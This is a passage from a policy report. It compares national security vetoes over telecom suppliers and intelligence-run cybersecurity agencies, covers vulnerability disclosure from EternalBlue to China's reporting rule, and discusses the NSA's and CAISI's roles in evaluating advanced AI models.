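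Some of this had a good security reason. A phone company that carries out wiretaps knows whom the FBI is watching, and the FBI would not want a foreign owner to find out. The agreement, which the FCC has published, also mentions the company's access to customers' servers and storage, and so to information that American privacy law protects.

But the agreement also made American surveillance easier. The *Post*'s sources said that such agreements gave agencies rapid access to data but did not themselves authorise surveillance. They also said that officials had delayed licences for months while negotiating terms that went beyond surveillance law. Level 3, which bought Global Crossing in 2011, replied that nothing in the agreement could force it to cooperate with unauthorised surveillance (Benton Institute's *Level 3 says Global Crossing deal with U.S. did not allow for snooping*). Both accounts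 may be right, because the agencies still needed legal authority for each request but had used a licence to ensure that the company was always ready to act on one.

### New Zealand's objection to Spark

New Zealand gives the power to stop a plan directly to a spy agency. The Telecommunications (Interception Capability and Security) Act 2013 covers changes to sensitive parts of a network, and works in five steps:

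1. The operator notifies the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), the signals intelligence agency, of its plan.
2. The GCSB's director-general assesses the plan. If it poses more than a minimal risk, the operator may not go ahead.
3. The operator can propose a way to remove or reduce the risk, which the director-general accepts or rejects.
4. If a significant risk remains, the director-general can refer the case to the minister responsible for the GCSB. A commissioner who normally reviews intelligence warrants examines the material first.
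5. The minister can order the operator to change or abandon the plan.

In 2018 Spark, one of New Zealand's three mobile operators, told the GCSB that it planned to use Huawei equipment in its 5G radio access network, the part that connects phones to cell towers. On 28 November the director-general, Andrew Hampton, replied that the plan would raise significant national security risks. Spark New Zealand announced the same day that the law now prevented it from going ahead. The GCSB (2018) confirmed that it had found "a significant network security risk" and declined to comment further while the process continued. It also would not release its evidence, according to Technology Decisions' *NZ's Spark blocked from using Huawei gear for 5G*.

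Spark had reached only the third step. It could have offered safeguards and, if Hampton rejected them, waited to see whether he would take the case to the minister. Bennett, a technology journalist, wrote that the objection was technically not a ban but would be so difficult to challenge that it amounted to "a hard ban". Spark's managing director, Simon Moutter, had passionately defended Huawei in a speech earlier that month. But the company also wanted to launch 5G by July 2020, and changing supplier was easier than arguing with the GCSB. Spark said in a statement quoted by the NZ Herald that the decision would not prevent it from meeting that date, and it opened its first 5G service in September 2019 with equipment from Nokia.

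GovTech Review's *NZ GCSB denies facing US pressure to ban Huawei* reported that Hampton told parliament's intelligence committee foreign governments had not pressured him. He also said the assessment was the agency's first of a 5G plan under the Act. He may well have been right about both the risk and the pressure, but outsiders cannot check. The unfinished assessment was enough to stop the plan, and no minister had to take responsibility for the outcome.

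### Sweden's courts and the secret evidence

Since 2020, Sweden's Post and Telecom Authority (PTS), a civilian regulator, has had to consult the Security Service and the Armed Forces before it licenses radio frequencies, though the law gives them no veto. In October 2020 PTS approved four companies to take part in a 5G auction, on condition that they installed no new equipment from Huawei or its Chinese rival ZTE in the "central functions" of their networks. The companies had to remove existing Huawei and ZTE equipment from those functions by 1 January 2025, and by then the functions also had to work without staff or facilities abroad.

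Huawei appealed, and the administrative court, Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, suspended the conditions that affected the company, citing the financial damage and loss of goodwill they could cause. A higher court soon lifted the suspension (JURIST's *Sweden court upholds 5G sales ban against Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2021)), and PTS held the auction in January 2021.

One of Huawei's main complaints was that PTS had handed the decision to the security agencies. PTS came close to admitting this when it told the court that it lacked the remit, the expertise and the overall picture to reach a different view in practice about threats to Sweden. The Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021) still ruled that PTS had acted independently, because the other two agencies were its equals and could not tell it what to decide. The court of appeal, the Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), agreed. This is a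 fair reading of the law, but PTS would have found it very hard to go against the security agencies.

Huawei also submitted a PTS file note from October 2019. Huawei said the note recorded that PTS and the Security Service disagreed about the licence conditions and that officials had sought political guidance. It added that the security agencies had seen no reason to exclude any supplier until shortly before the decision. PTS replied that it had only kept government officials informed, and that they had never expressed a view on the conditions. The court of appeal thought the note proved nothing about a decision made a year later.

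The Security Service said its assessment drew on classified information, and the administrative court gave the two agencies' analysis great weight because only they had a full picture of the threat. The judges appear to have relied on the agencies' summaries and a Security Service witness rather than on the intelligence itself. Huawei could call its own witnesses at a three-day hearing and dispute the agencies' conclusions, but it couldn't examine the intelligence behind them.

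The standard of proof also favoured PTS. The law allows conditions if it "can be assumed" that harm to Sweden's security would otherwise follow, which the administrative court read as requiring objective grounds and a slight balance of probability. The court of appeal added a requirement from EU case law that the threat be genuine, present and sufficiently serious, and found that it was.

PTS argued that the Chinese state could put pressure on Huawei, for example to hide code in a software update or to withhold spare parts. It did not claim that Huawei's products had technical flaws. Huawei submitted legal opinions that Chinese intelligence law gave the state no power to order such things. The court of appeal considered these irrelevant, since China's courts are not independent and the Communist Party was extending its control over society. The worry about state pressure is reasonable for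 equipment in networks with 25-year licences. But it left Huawei with very little to say in its defence, because no test of its products could show what Beijing might demand in ten years.

The administrative court said that PTS should have heard Huawei before making the decision, but let the ban stand because it found the decision correct anyway. The court of appeal disagreed, holding that PTS had no such duty because its decision was addressed to the operators and Huawei was not a party to the case. PTS could therefore ban a company's products by name without first hearing from the company. The June 2022 judgment could not be appealed, but Huawei also brought an investment claim against Sweden at ICSID, *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden*, in which the tribunal set May 2025 as the deadline for the final briefs.

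### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tested Huawei's equipment for a decade before banning it. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the NCSC, part of GCHQ, decided which products it examined. The centre's 39 staff needed the same level of clearance as members of the intelligence services.

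An oversight board has supervised the centre since 2014. The oversight board's chair is the chief executive of the NCSC, who also sits on GCHQ's board, and its deputy chair is a Huawei executive. The other members come from government and the telecom industry. The board reports annually to the prime minister's national security adviser, and the government published these reports for several years.

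The centre's analysts read Huawei's source code, the instructions that its programmers write. This is useful only if the same code runs in British networks, so the NCSC also wanted "binary equivalence". To check this, testers build software from the source code and compare it with the software that operators install. An unexplained difference could be a harmless result of how Huawei assembled the software or a hidden function. Huawei met this requirement for only eight product versions in 2020, ten years after the centre opened, although it promised to do so for all new official releases from that December (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021)).

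The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the testers learned more. In 2016 it reported that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 it could give "only limited assurance" of this, and a year later it said the same about the long term. The problem was defects caused by poor engineering. As Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post*, the board ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause.

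The 2020 report disclosed a vulnerability of "national significance" that had forced British operators to take extraordinary action before anyone could exploit it (Commsrisk's *UK Spooks Found Huawei Network Flaw with ‘National Significance’*). Huawei had made only limited progress on older problems, but the board still considered the risks manageable (Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*).

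Some of the work clearly improved security. Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. Many of its circuit boards in British networks ran an operating system that was about to lose mainstream support from its maker. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to fix. But the 2021 report found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software, which means that the centre was more effective at finding faults than at getting Huawei to prevent new ones.

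HCSEC is the strongest example of an intelligence agency running technical evaluations and reporting on them in public. HCSEC's oversight board named Huawei, described its faults and admitted the limits of the board's own assurance. The board's members, including Huawei's representative, approved the 2021 report unanimously and agreed that it needed no confidential annex. The board also published the results of an annual audit by Ernst & Young, which checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei. In 2020, for example, hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products to test. The public did not get full details of each vulnerability, which would have helped attackers, and could not know whether GCHQ had kept any flaws secret for its own use.

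The openness depended on ministers' goodwill. Each page of the 2021 report carries a notice that the information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Nearly two years later, the government had not published another. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a *Telegraph* report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided not to publish. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, it was unclear whether the board was still producing reports. If the *Telegraph* was right, a minister rather than GCHQ ended the practice of publishing them.

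The technical findings did not lead directly to the ban. In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, ministers still decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks, provided the centre continued its work. In May, the United States tightened its sanctions to stop chipmakers abroad from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Huawei would have to redesign some products around unfamiliar parts, and the NCSC was concerned that it and HCSEC could no longer give sufficient assurance about them. On 14 July ministers announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

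American sanctions were therefore the immediate cause. Ministers were also under political pressure, because Washington had been lobbying for a ban and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March. But the centre's work gave the NCSC's advice more weight. Ten years of tests had shown how hard it was to vouch for Huawei's existing products, so the NCSC could credibly say that redesigned ones would be harder still.

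### What the vetoes achieved and what they cost

| Country | Who could block | Published reasons | Route of appeal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FCC, on the advice of three departments | Detailed order, with extra classified evidence | Federal appeals courts | FCC refused China Mobile (2019) and revoked China Telecom's licences (2021) |
| New Zealand | GCSB at first, then a minister | A finding of significant risk, without the evidence | Offer of safeguards, a commissioner's review before any ministerial order, or a court challenge | Spark launched 5G with Nokia instead |
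| Sweden | PTS, on the advice of the Security Service and Armed Forces | Summary of the threat, without the intelligence | Two levels of court | Ban on Huawei in central functions, which both courts upheld |
| Britain | Ministers, on the NCSC's advice | Annual technical reports until 2021; a public statement on the ban | Court challenge | No new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020; removal by the end of 2027 |

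Britain has the best evidence of a security benefit, because the board could list faults that the centre had found and Huawei had fixed. Elsewhere the benefit is harder to show, since nobody can count the acts of sabotage a veto may have prevented. Removing a carrier that a hostile state controls closes off one way into a network, and China Telecom's breach of its earlier agreement suggests milder conditions had not worked.

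Hackers can also break into networks that have no foreign owner. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers working for China had broken into several American telecom companies, stolen customers' call records, and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. The known victims included AT&T and Verizon, both American companies, so a review of foreign ownership would not have helped. Stricter security rules for all operators, like those Britain passed in 2021, address this risk more directly.

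The bans were also expensive. The British government estimated that its 2020 restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Having fewer suppliers can also be a security risk, because a fault in one company's equipment then affects more of the network. The Swedish court of appeal accepted this, but said that this risk could not justify using products that were themselves a risk, and that at least two other suppliers remained.

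The security bodies' formal powers made little difference to the results. All of them got what they wanted, even though the GCSB could halt a plan on its own authority and Team Telecom and the Swedish agencies could only advise. Their powers made more difference to what companies and the public were told. The FCC had to defend a detailed decision in court, whereas the GCSB had to tell the public almost nothing.

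Britain and New Zealand are close intelligence allies and were worried about the same company, but Britain published long annual reports while New Zealand published a brief statement. This suggests that much of the secrecy was a choice. However, engineering faults are easier to publish than intelligence about Beijing's intentions, and New Zealand's GCSB may have relied more on that kind of intelligence.

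### How AI models differ from network equipment

The telecom vetoes mostly concerned foreign companies that might have to obey a hostile government. The American process for AI models is mainly about what a model can do, whoever makes it, and most of the leading developers are American. Knowing about Chinese influence over Huawei doesn't help a security agency judge how well an American model can hack. Somebody has to test the model to find that out, so HCSEC is a closer precedent than Team Telecom or the GCSB.

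HCSEC's record gives little reason to expect firm guarantees from AI testers. Its staff had the source code, years of experience and only one company to study, and still could not fully vouch for that company's products. AI testers have a harder job, because a model's abilities come from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. They can easily check that a company has released the same model they tested, but this doesn't reveal abilities their tests missed.

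Networks are also slow to change. Swedish operators had just over four years to remove Huawei's equipment, and British ones had more than seven, so officials have good reason to object before anyone installs it. They have less need to block an AI model in advance if its developer runs it on its own computers, because the developer can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can get back every copy that people have downloaded.

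Appeals help an AI company much less than a telecom company. Huawei waited 20 months for a final judgment in Sweden, and China Telecom waited 14 months after the FCC's decision. If they had won, they could still have sold equipment or services for years, because networks and licences last a long time. An AI model may be out of date within a few months, so its developer could win in court too late to sell it. Even a temporary objection like the one Spark received could keep a model off the market until it was obsolete.

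## What happened when intelligence agencies ran civilian cybersecurity?

A telecom regulator can demand an operator's plans before granting a licence, but a cyber agency often learns of a break-in only if the victim chooses to call. Britain, Denmark and Sweden have put their national cybersecurity centres inside intelligence services, while France and Germany keep theirs outside. Denmark offers the best evidence of how this affects trust, because it ran its centre inside its defence intelligence service for almost 12 years and then moved a large part of it out.

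### Britain's centre inside GCHQ

Britain opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2016 as a single point of contact for companies, officials and the public. Before then, GCHQ had shared information with other departments slowly and warily because it was unsure how they would use it, according to *Analyse af forankringen af CFCS' virksomhedsrettede indsats* (2023), a Danish defence ministry study that drew partly on interviews about the British system. Placing the centre inside GCHQ gave its staff access to secret intelligence and to the country's best technical experts, and made cooperation with foreign intelligence services easier.

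GCHQ then had to make the centre less forbidding. The NCSC has its own building, which visitors can enter without a security clearance. Companies can also second vetted staff to the centre through the Industry 100 scheme. The Danish ministry concluded that Britain had built strong mutual trust in this way, although it gave no figures.

Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported in 2018 that websites posing as British government bodies had stayed online for a median of 42 hours before the centre began a takedown service, and 10 hours afterwards. This helped the public, but it is weak evidence for putting a cyber agency inside GCHQ, because a contractor found the sites and asked hosting companies to remove them, which a civilian agency could also have arranged.

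### Why Denmark moved part of its centre

Denmark created its Centre for Cyber Security (CFCS) in December 2012 as part of the Defence Intelligence Service (FE), for much the same reasons Britain later had. The centre ran a network of sensors that monitored the internet traffic of public bodies and important companies for attacks. Companies could normally choose whether to join.

In 2021 the political parties behind Denmark's defence agreement asked for a study of whether the Centre for Cyber Security belonged under the Danish Defence Intelligence Service (FE). The ministry consulted ten organisations, mostly business groups. Several reported that companies hesitated to join the centre's sensor network because they could not see how it used their data and expected little benefit. Some said that the need to declassify information delayed warnings. The centre also supervised telecom security,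 and one organisation said telecom companies were reluctant to let the centre monitor their traffic because it could also penalise them.

These reports come from trade bodies describing their members, and the study does not report how many companies stayed out. Respondents were also less hostile to intelligence than the complaints suggest. Most still wanted the centre's work to draw on FE's secrets, and one blamed the problems on the centre's culture rather than its place in FE.

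FE argued that it could share its best intelligence only with a centre under its own roof, because foreign services had to trust that their secrets would go no further. It could pass intelligence to the centre without restriction, while the centre could pass sensor data to FE only in very special cases. The centre said that nobody had broken these rules. But the country's human rights institute had complained, in Institut for Menneskerettigheder's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov* (2019), that the only legal barrier between the centre's data and FE's spies was guidance from the defence ministry. Companies therefore had to trust a rule that the ministry could rewrite. (Australia has since put limits on such reuse into law.)

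On 29 August 2024, a royal resolution created a Ministry for Civil Protection and Emergency Preparedness and gave it much of the centre's work. Distrust of FE was probably only one reason. *Samfundssikkerhed under opbrud* (Behrndtz and Back, 2025) describes years of criticism of the centre's secrecy, but also notes that the new ministry took over tasks from eight other ministries in a wider attempt to coordinate emergency planning and protect critical infrastructure.

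The move also left the most sensitive work with FE, which kept the sensor network and the operational defence against attacks. A minister's written answer to parliament, Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 3 fra Folketingets Forsvars-, Samfundssikkerheds- og Beredskabsudvalg* (2025), lists what went to the civilian ministry: telecom security, cybersecurity standards, the EU's cybersecurity directive and the role of national IT security authority. Denmark had separated telecom supervision from monitoring, which met one of the companies' complaints, but a company that joined the sensor network was still sending its data to an intelligence service.

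The civilian ministry has since decided to build its own monitoring network. It expects to build the network in phases from 2026 and have it fully working from 2029, according to Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab's *Nyt fælles 24/7-situationscenter og særlig indsats på cyberområdet i lyset af hybridkrig*. The network and two related operations centres will cost about 1 billion kroner over four years. The 2023 study had warned that splitting the centre might cause such duplication.

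Staff who moved also lost access to intelligence. Behrndtz and Back interviewed employees before, during and after the change. At a meeting in December 2024, managers told staff leaving FE to hand in their access keys on the spot and gave them new ones that opened fewer doors. One employee said they could not do their job properly without intelligence. But another recalled a company that refused to let the centre look at its traffic "because we are an intelligence service". The interviews show the drawbacks of each arrangement, but not whether Danish companies now report more attacks or get warnings later, and no public count exists that would settle this.

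### Germany, France and Sweden

Germany separated its cyber agency from its spies much earlier. In 1991 it split the spies' cipher office into the BSI and a military body, according to Crypto Museum. BSI's *organisational overview* calls the agency "independent and neutral", although it is part of the interior ministry.

Critics doubt that the BSI can be neutral under the interior ministry. Herpig (2020), in *Die „Unabhängigkeit“ des BSI*, traces the controversy partly to the agency's origins and its work with the federal criminal police. He is more concerned that the ministry houses both bodies that should improve IT security and bodies that benefit from its weaknesses, such as police forces that want to get into suspects' phones. The digital policy group D64, in *Unabhängigkeit des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI)* (2024), opposed a change that would make it easier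 to dismiss the BSI's president. The government's latest plan, set out in *Mehr Sicherheit im Internet* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would give new powers to the BSI and two federal police forces together. Germany's experience suggests that leaving an intelligence service does not end the dual mission problem if the new parent ministry also employs hackers.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is separate from the intelligence services but works closely with them. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary committee that ANSSI's staff meet officers from the foreign and domestic services daily to compare analyses (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). They discuss attackers' tools and methods, but ANSSI does not pass on information it obtains from victims. Strubel said this separation strengthens victims' trust. He had an obvious interest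 in saying so, but the Danish companies' complaints also suggest it.

Incident counts can't show whether French companies trust ANSSI more than British companies trust the NCSC, because the two agencies decide differently what to count. ANSSI recorded 1,361 incidents in 2024, while the NCSC said it had given support in 430 in the year to August 2024.

Sweden has moved in the opposite direction from Denmark. Several agencies jointly ran its cyber centre from 2020 until November 2024, when it became part of FRA, the signals intelligence agency. The civil defence agency's cyber staff followed on 1 July 2026, as Nordic Defence Sector's *The cyber operations have been consolidated at FRA* reports. Eight days later the government made FRA the national contact point, through the centre, for companies that make advanced AI models (Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och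 stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026)). The decision gives FRA no power over those companies, but a developer that wants to discuss a dangerous model with the Swedish state will now talk first to a signals intelligence agency.

Few Swedish companies took part in a cybersecurity survey even when a civilian agency ran it. The civil defence agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar) reports in *Fortsatt allvarliga brister i Sveriges cybersäkerhetsarbete* that more than 300 public bodies took part in its 2025 survey, but too few private companies did for it to analyse their answers. The agency wanted the government to make participation compulsory. Companies may stay silent because they are busy, embarrassed or afraid of a fine, and moving a cyber agency out of an intelligence service would not change any of those reasons.

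### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Companies also have reason to be cautious because an agency responsible for both spying and cybersecurity will sooner or later find a flaw that it could either report or exploit. If it tells the software's maker, the maker can fix the flaw and protect everyone who installs the fix, including the foreign officials whose messages the agency was reading. The agency can keep reading those messages if it stays silent, but hospitals and banks that use the same software remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw or steals the agency's tool for exploiting it.

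The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. One of them called the intelligence it produced "unreal". A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool, and the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

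On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department put the cost at £92 million, most of it for repairing and restoring computers afterwards. Companies that model risk have made rough estimates of the worldwide damage, ranging from $4 billion to $8 billion.

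Six weeks after WannaCry, Russia's military intelligence service attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that used EternalBlue among other methods and spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain had lost more than €300 million.

The NSA was only partly responsible for these losses. Other governments carried out the attacks, and Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. Britain's National Audit Office found that the affected health bodies could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures. Still, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the tool. If it had reported the flaw immediately, users would have had years to install the fix instead of two months.

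### How the United States and Britain decide

The White House published its equities process in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. (An earlier version had existed since 2010, mostly in secret.) The process works like this:

1. An agency obtains a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends a description to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends telling the maker or keeping the flaw.
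2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five working days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, specialists from both sides meet within seven working days to look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, the dispute goes to a review board of ten departments and agencies, which can decide by majority vote. A losing agency can take the case to the National Security Council.
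5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

If the NSA finds a flaw in a program that both a foreign ministry and American power companies use, the Energy Department might object to keeping the flaw secret, and the Commerce Department might worry about the American firm that sells the program. Both departments have seats on the board that reviews such decisions, as do the Treasury and Homeland Security, so the NSA can be overruled. But agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can exempt a flaw from review, so an agency that buys a hacking tool may never have to defend keeping secret the flaw that the tool exploits.

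The results are hard to judge. The first public count, for 2023, reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which had entered the process in earlier years. It did not include the number the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Even if this is right, the percentage gives every flaw equal weight, so the one EternalBlue exploited would have counted as a single flaw among the rest, regardless of the damage it could do.

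In 2018 Britain published its own process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first and refers difficult cases to a GCHQ board, usually chaired by an NCSC official. The NCSC's chief executive leads a committee that oversees the system. Officials presume they should disclose a flaw, and they review any decision to keep one secret at least every 12 months. A senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, checks how GCHQ applies the rules.

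Defenders chair the British system, but they work for GCHQ. Civilian departments join the discussion when officials think they are needed, whereas several have permanent seats on the American board. Germany has no such procedure, as Green members of the Bundestag complained in November 2026 (GRÜN DIGITAL's *BSI-Bericht mahnt* (2026)).

Both governments do disclose some serious flaws that an agency interested only in breaking into computers would keep secret. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that, like the one EternalBlue exploited, could have let a malicious program spread from computer to computer without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft thought it so dangerous that it issued fixes even for versions it no longer supported. The NSA reported another Windows flaw in January 2020 and, unusually, let Microsoft name it as the source.

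### China's rule on reporting flaws

Since September 2021, China has instead required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. A fix often takes weeks, so the ministry may learn of many flaws while users are still exposed. The rule also forbids people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

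The government soon showed that it expected prompt reports. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of websites and services, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because Alibaba had not reported the flaw to the ministry quickly enough.

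In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, traced the path of these reports from the industry ministry's database to bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security. In 2022 Microsoft had suggested that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Neither the researchers nor Microsoft could show that a particular company's report had led to a particular attack.

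In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, compared China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, with its American equivalent. The Chinese database was usually faster, listing flaws an average of 13 days after they became public, compared with 33 days for the American one. But it published the most dangerous flaws between 21 and 156 days later than less serious ones. It took 57 days to list one Microsoft Office flaw, which hackers linked to China were using in the meantime.

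When Recorded Future checked the database again a few months later, it found that someone had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 flaws with unusually long delays, which made the delays disappear. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for this, and the changes strengthen the suspicion that intelligence officers were holding back entries for flaws they could use.

The studies have limits. All these flaws were already public elsewhere, so the delays mainly kept Chinese readers uninformed. Serious flaws may also take longer to check, which could explain some of the delay. The data predate the 2021 rule, under which the state can learn of flaws that nobody has published, and outsiders can't measure how long those flaws are held back.

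### The AI clearinghouse

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and the Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to help with the backlog. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and the national cyber director when setting it up. The order also requires the clearinghouse to keep participants from duplicating one another's searches, check that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for repairs.

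It could therefore hold a long list of confirmed, unfixed weaknesses in American software. The order does not state whether the NSA may see the list. It also does not ban using the flaws for spying or mention the equities process. An AI company that finds a flaw in a widely used program has good reason to ask who will read its report.

The arrangement is still much milder than China's. Companies take part voluntarily, a civilian department is in charge, and nothing in the order stops a company from reporting a flaw directly to the software's maker. The NSA can't easily keep a flaw secret once two companies know about it, but it might benefit from a delay. If engineers can fix only a hundred of a thousand flaws in a month, an agency that advises on which to fix first could argue for leaving one that is useful to it until later. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this.

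AI also weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20% in a Harvard study. At RAND's rate, a flaw has a 75% chance of staying secret for five years, which is about how long the NSA reportedly kept the flaw used by EternalBlue. At 20%, the chance is 33%. If AI raised the rate to 50%, the chance would be 3%. Nobody knows the present rate, but the Swedish government noted in its decision that new models find flaws considerably faster than earlier ones, and rival intelligence services have such models too.

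### The NSA as both judge and customer

The NSA is also a customer for the models it judges. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wants "access to all the models" and added that "we're going to take advantage of that". Under a June 2026 national security directive described by Defense One, intelligence and defence agencies must give their staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA's director also sets the threshold for a programme that offers the government early access to models.

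This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. A low threshold would bring more models into the programme, giving the agency early access to them. The agency might also play down the danger of a model it relies on, since public alarm could lead to restrictions like those that cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 in June. Because the threshold and the results are secret, outsiders couldn't detect a bias in either direction.

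The NSA has reportedly used Mythos on American military networks and those of rival states. The United States and its rivals use many of the same programs, so a flaw that Mythos finds in a foreign network may also exist in an American hospital, and the NSA has to decide whether to recommend disclosing it. Kosiba said that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. That is a reasonable promise about surveillance, but it doesn't settle whether the agency should disclose a flaw, because keeping one secret can be legal.

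Supporters of the NSA's role can reply that people who break into networks make better testers. A tester without that experience may overrate a model because it solves artificial puzzles, or may miss a modest-looking skill that would matter greatly in a real attack. The flaws that GCHQ and the NSA reported to Microsoft show that this knowledge can also help people who protect networks.

The reply is convincing about who should test models but less so about who should set the threshold, because ANSSI's daily meetings with the French intelligence services show that a separate agency can draw on attackers' knowledge. The case of the Danish staff who lost their access keys suggests that such an agency may get less of it. EternalBlue is a reason for caution about the NSA's judgement, since the agency understood the tool's value better than anyone and still lost control of it.

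## What happens to transparency about AI models?

Outsiders could check the NSA's judgements about AI models more easily if another public body published its own tests. CAISI was the obvious body to do this. But on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

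### What CAISI stopped publishing

The government has not released the instruction, so the best guide to its scope is what CAISI published before and after it. NIST's list of the centre's news is incomplete and omits CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The record below includes that evaluation and begins in June 2025, when the centre became CAISI.

| Published by CAISI | June 2025 to 8 June 2026 | 9 June to early December 2026 |
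|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 3 (DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 3 (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) |
| Evaluations devoted to American models | 0 | 0 |
| Guidance, research and consultations | 5 | 2 |

CAISI published three evaluations in the year before the *Journal*'s story and three in the six months after it, so the number did not fall. It also issued draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. If Cairncross stopped all publication, the ban lasted less than six weeks, because NIST (2026) released the report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 17 July.

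The centre had stopped publishing evaluations of American models much earlier. In late 2024 it joined UK AISI in publishing tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST lists no later evaluation devoted to an American model. The series stopped 18 months before the June instruction, so the instruction can't have ended it, though it may have blocked reports that CAISI was about to publish.

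Most of CAISI's work was never public. Of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026, NIST had published about five, including the two from 2024. The published share may be somewhat higher, because one report can draw on several evaluations. The companies and other officials could learn from the unpublished evaluations, but independent researchers could not.

The reports on Chinese models contain a surprising amount about American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The American companies' outer safeguards were off for this test. CAISI published this hacking score for Mythos Preview, whose abilities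 had prompted the June order, five weeks after CAISI was reportedly told to be quiet.

The most likely explanation is that CAISI is allowed to report on Chinese models, with American scores for comparison, but not on American models in their own right. If so, the instruction mostly turned an existing habit into a rule. The most important gap is the test of Anthropic's model that CAISI seems to have run days before the Commerce Department forced the model off the market on 12 June. NIST's list has no report of that test, so the public can't check whether the results supported the ban.

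The choice of subjects suits an administration that wants to show American companies in the lead, but the reports don't read like propaganda. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that it was harder to hijack than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

### Senator Budd's letter

On 26 June Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported ban. He argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings, and that its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and sent a copy of the letter to the agency's director, Joshua Rudd. Budd evidently saw no conflict between giving the NSA a large role and letting a civilian centre publish.

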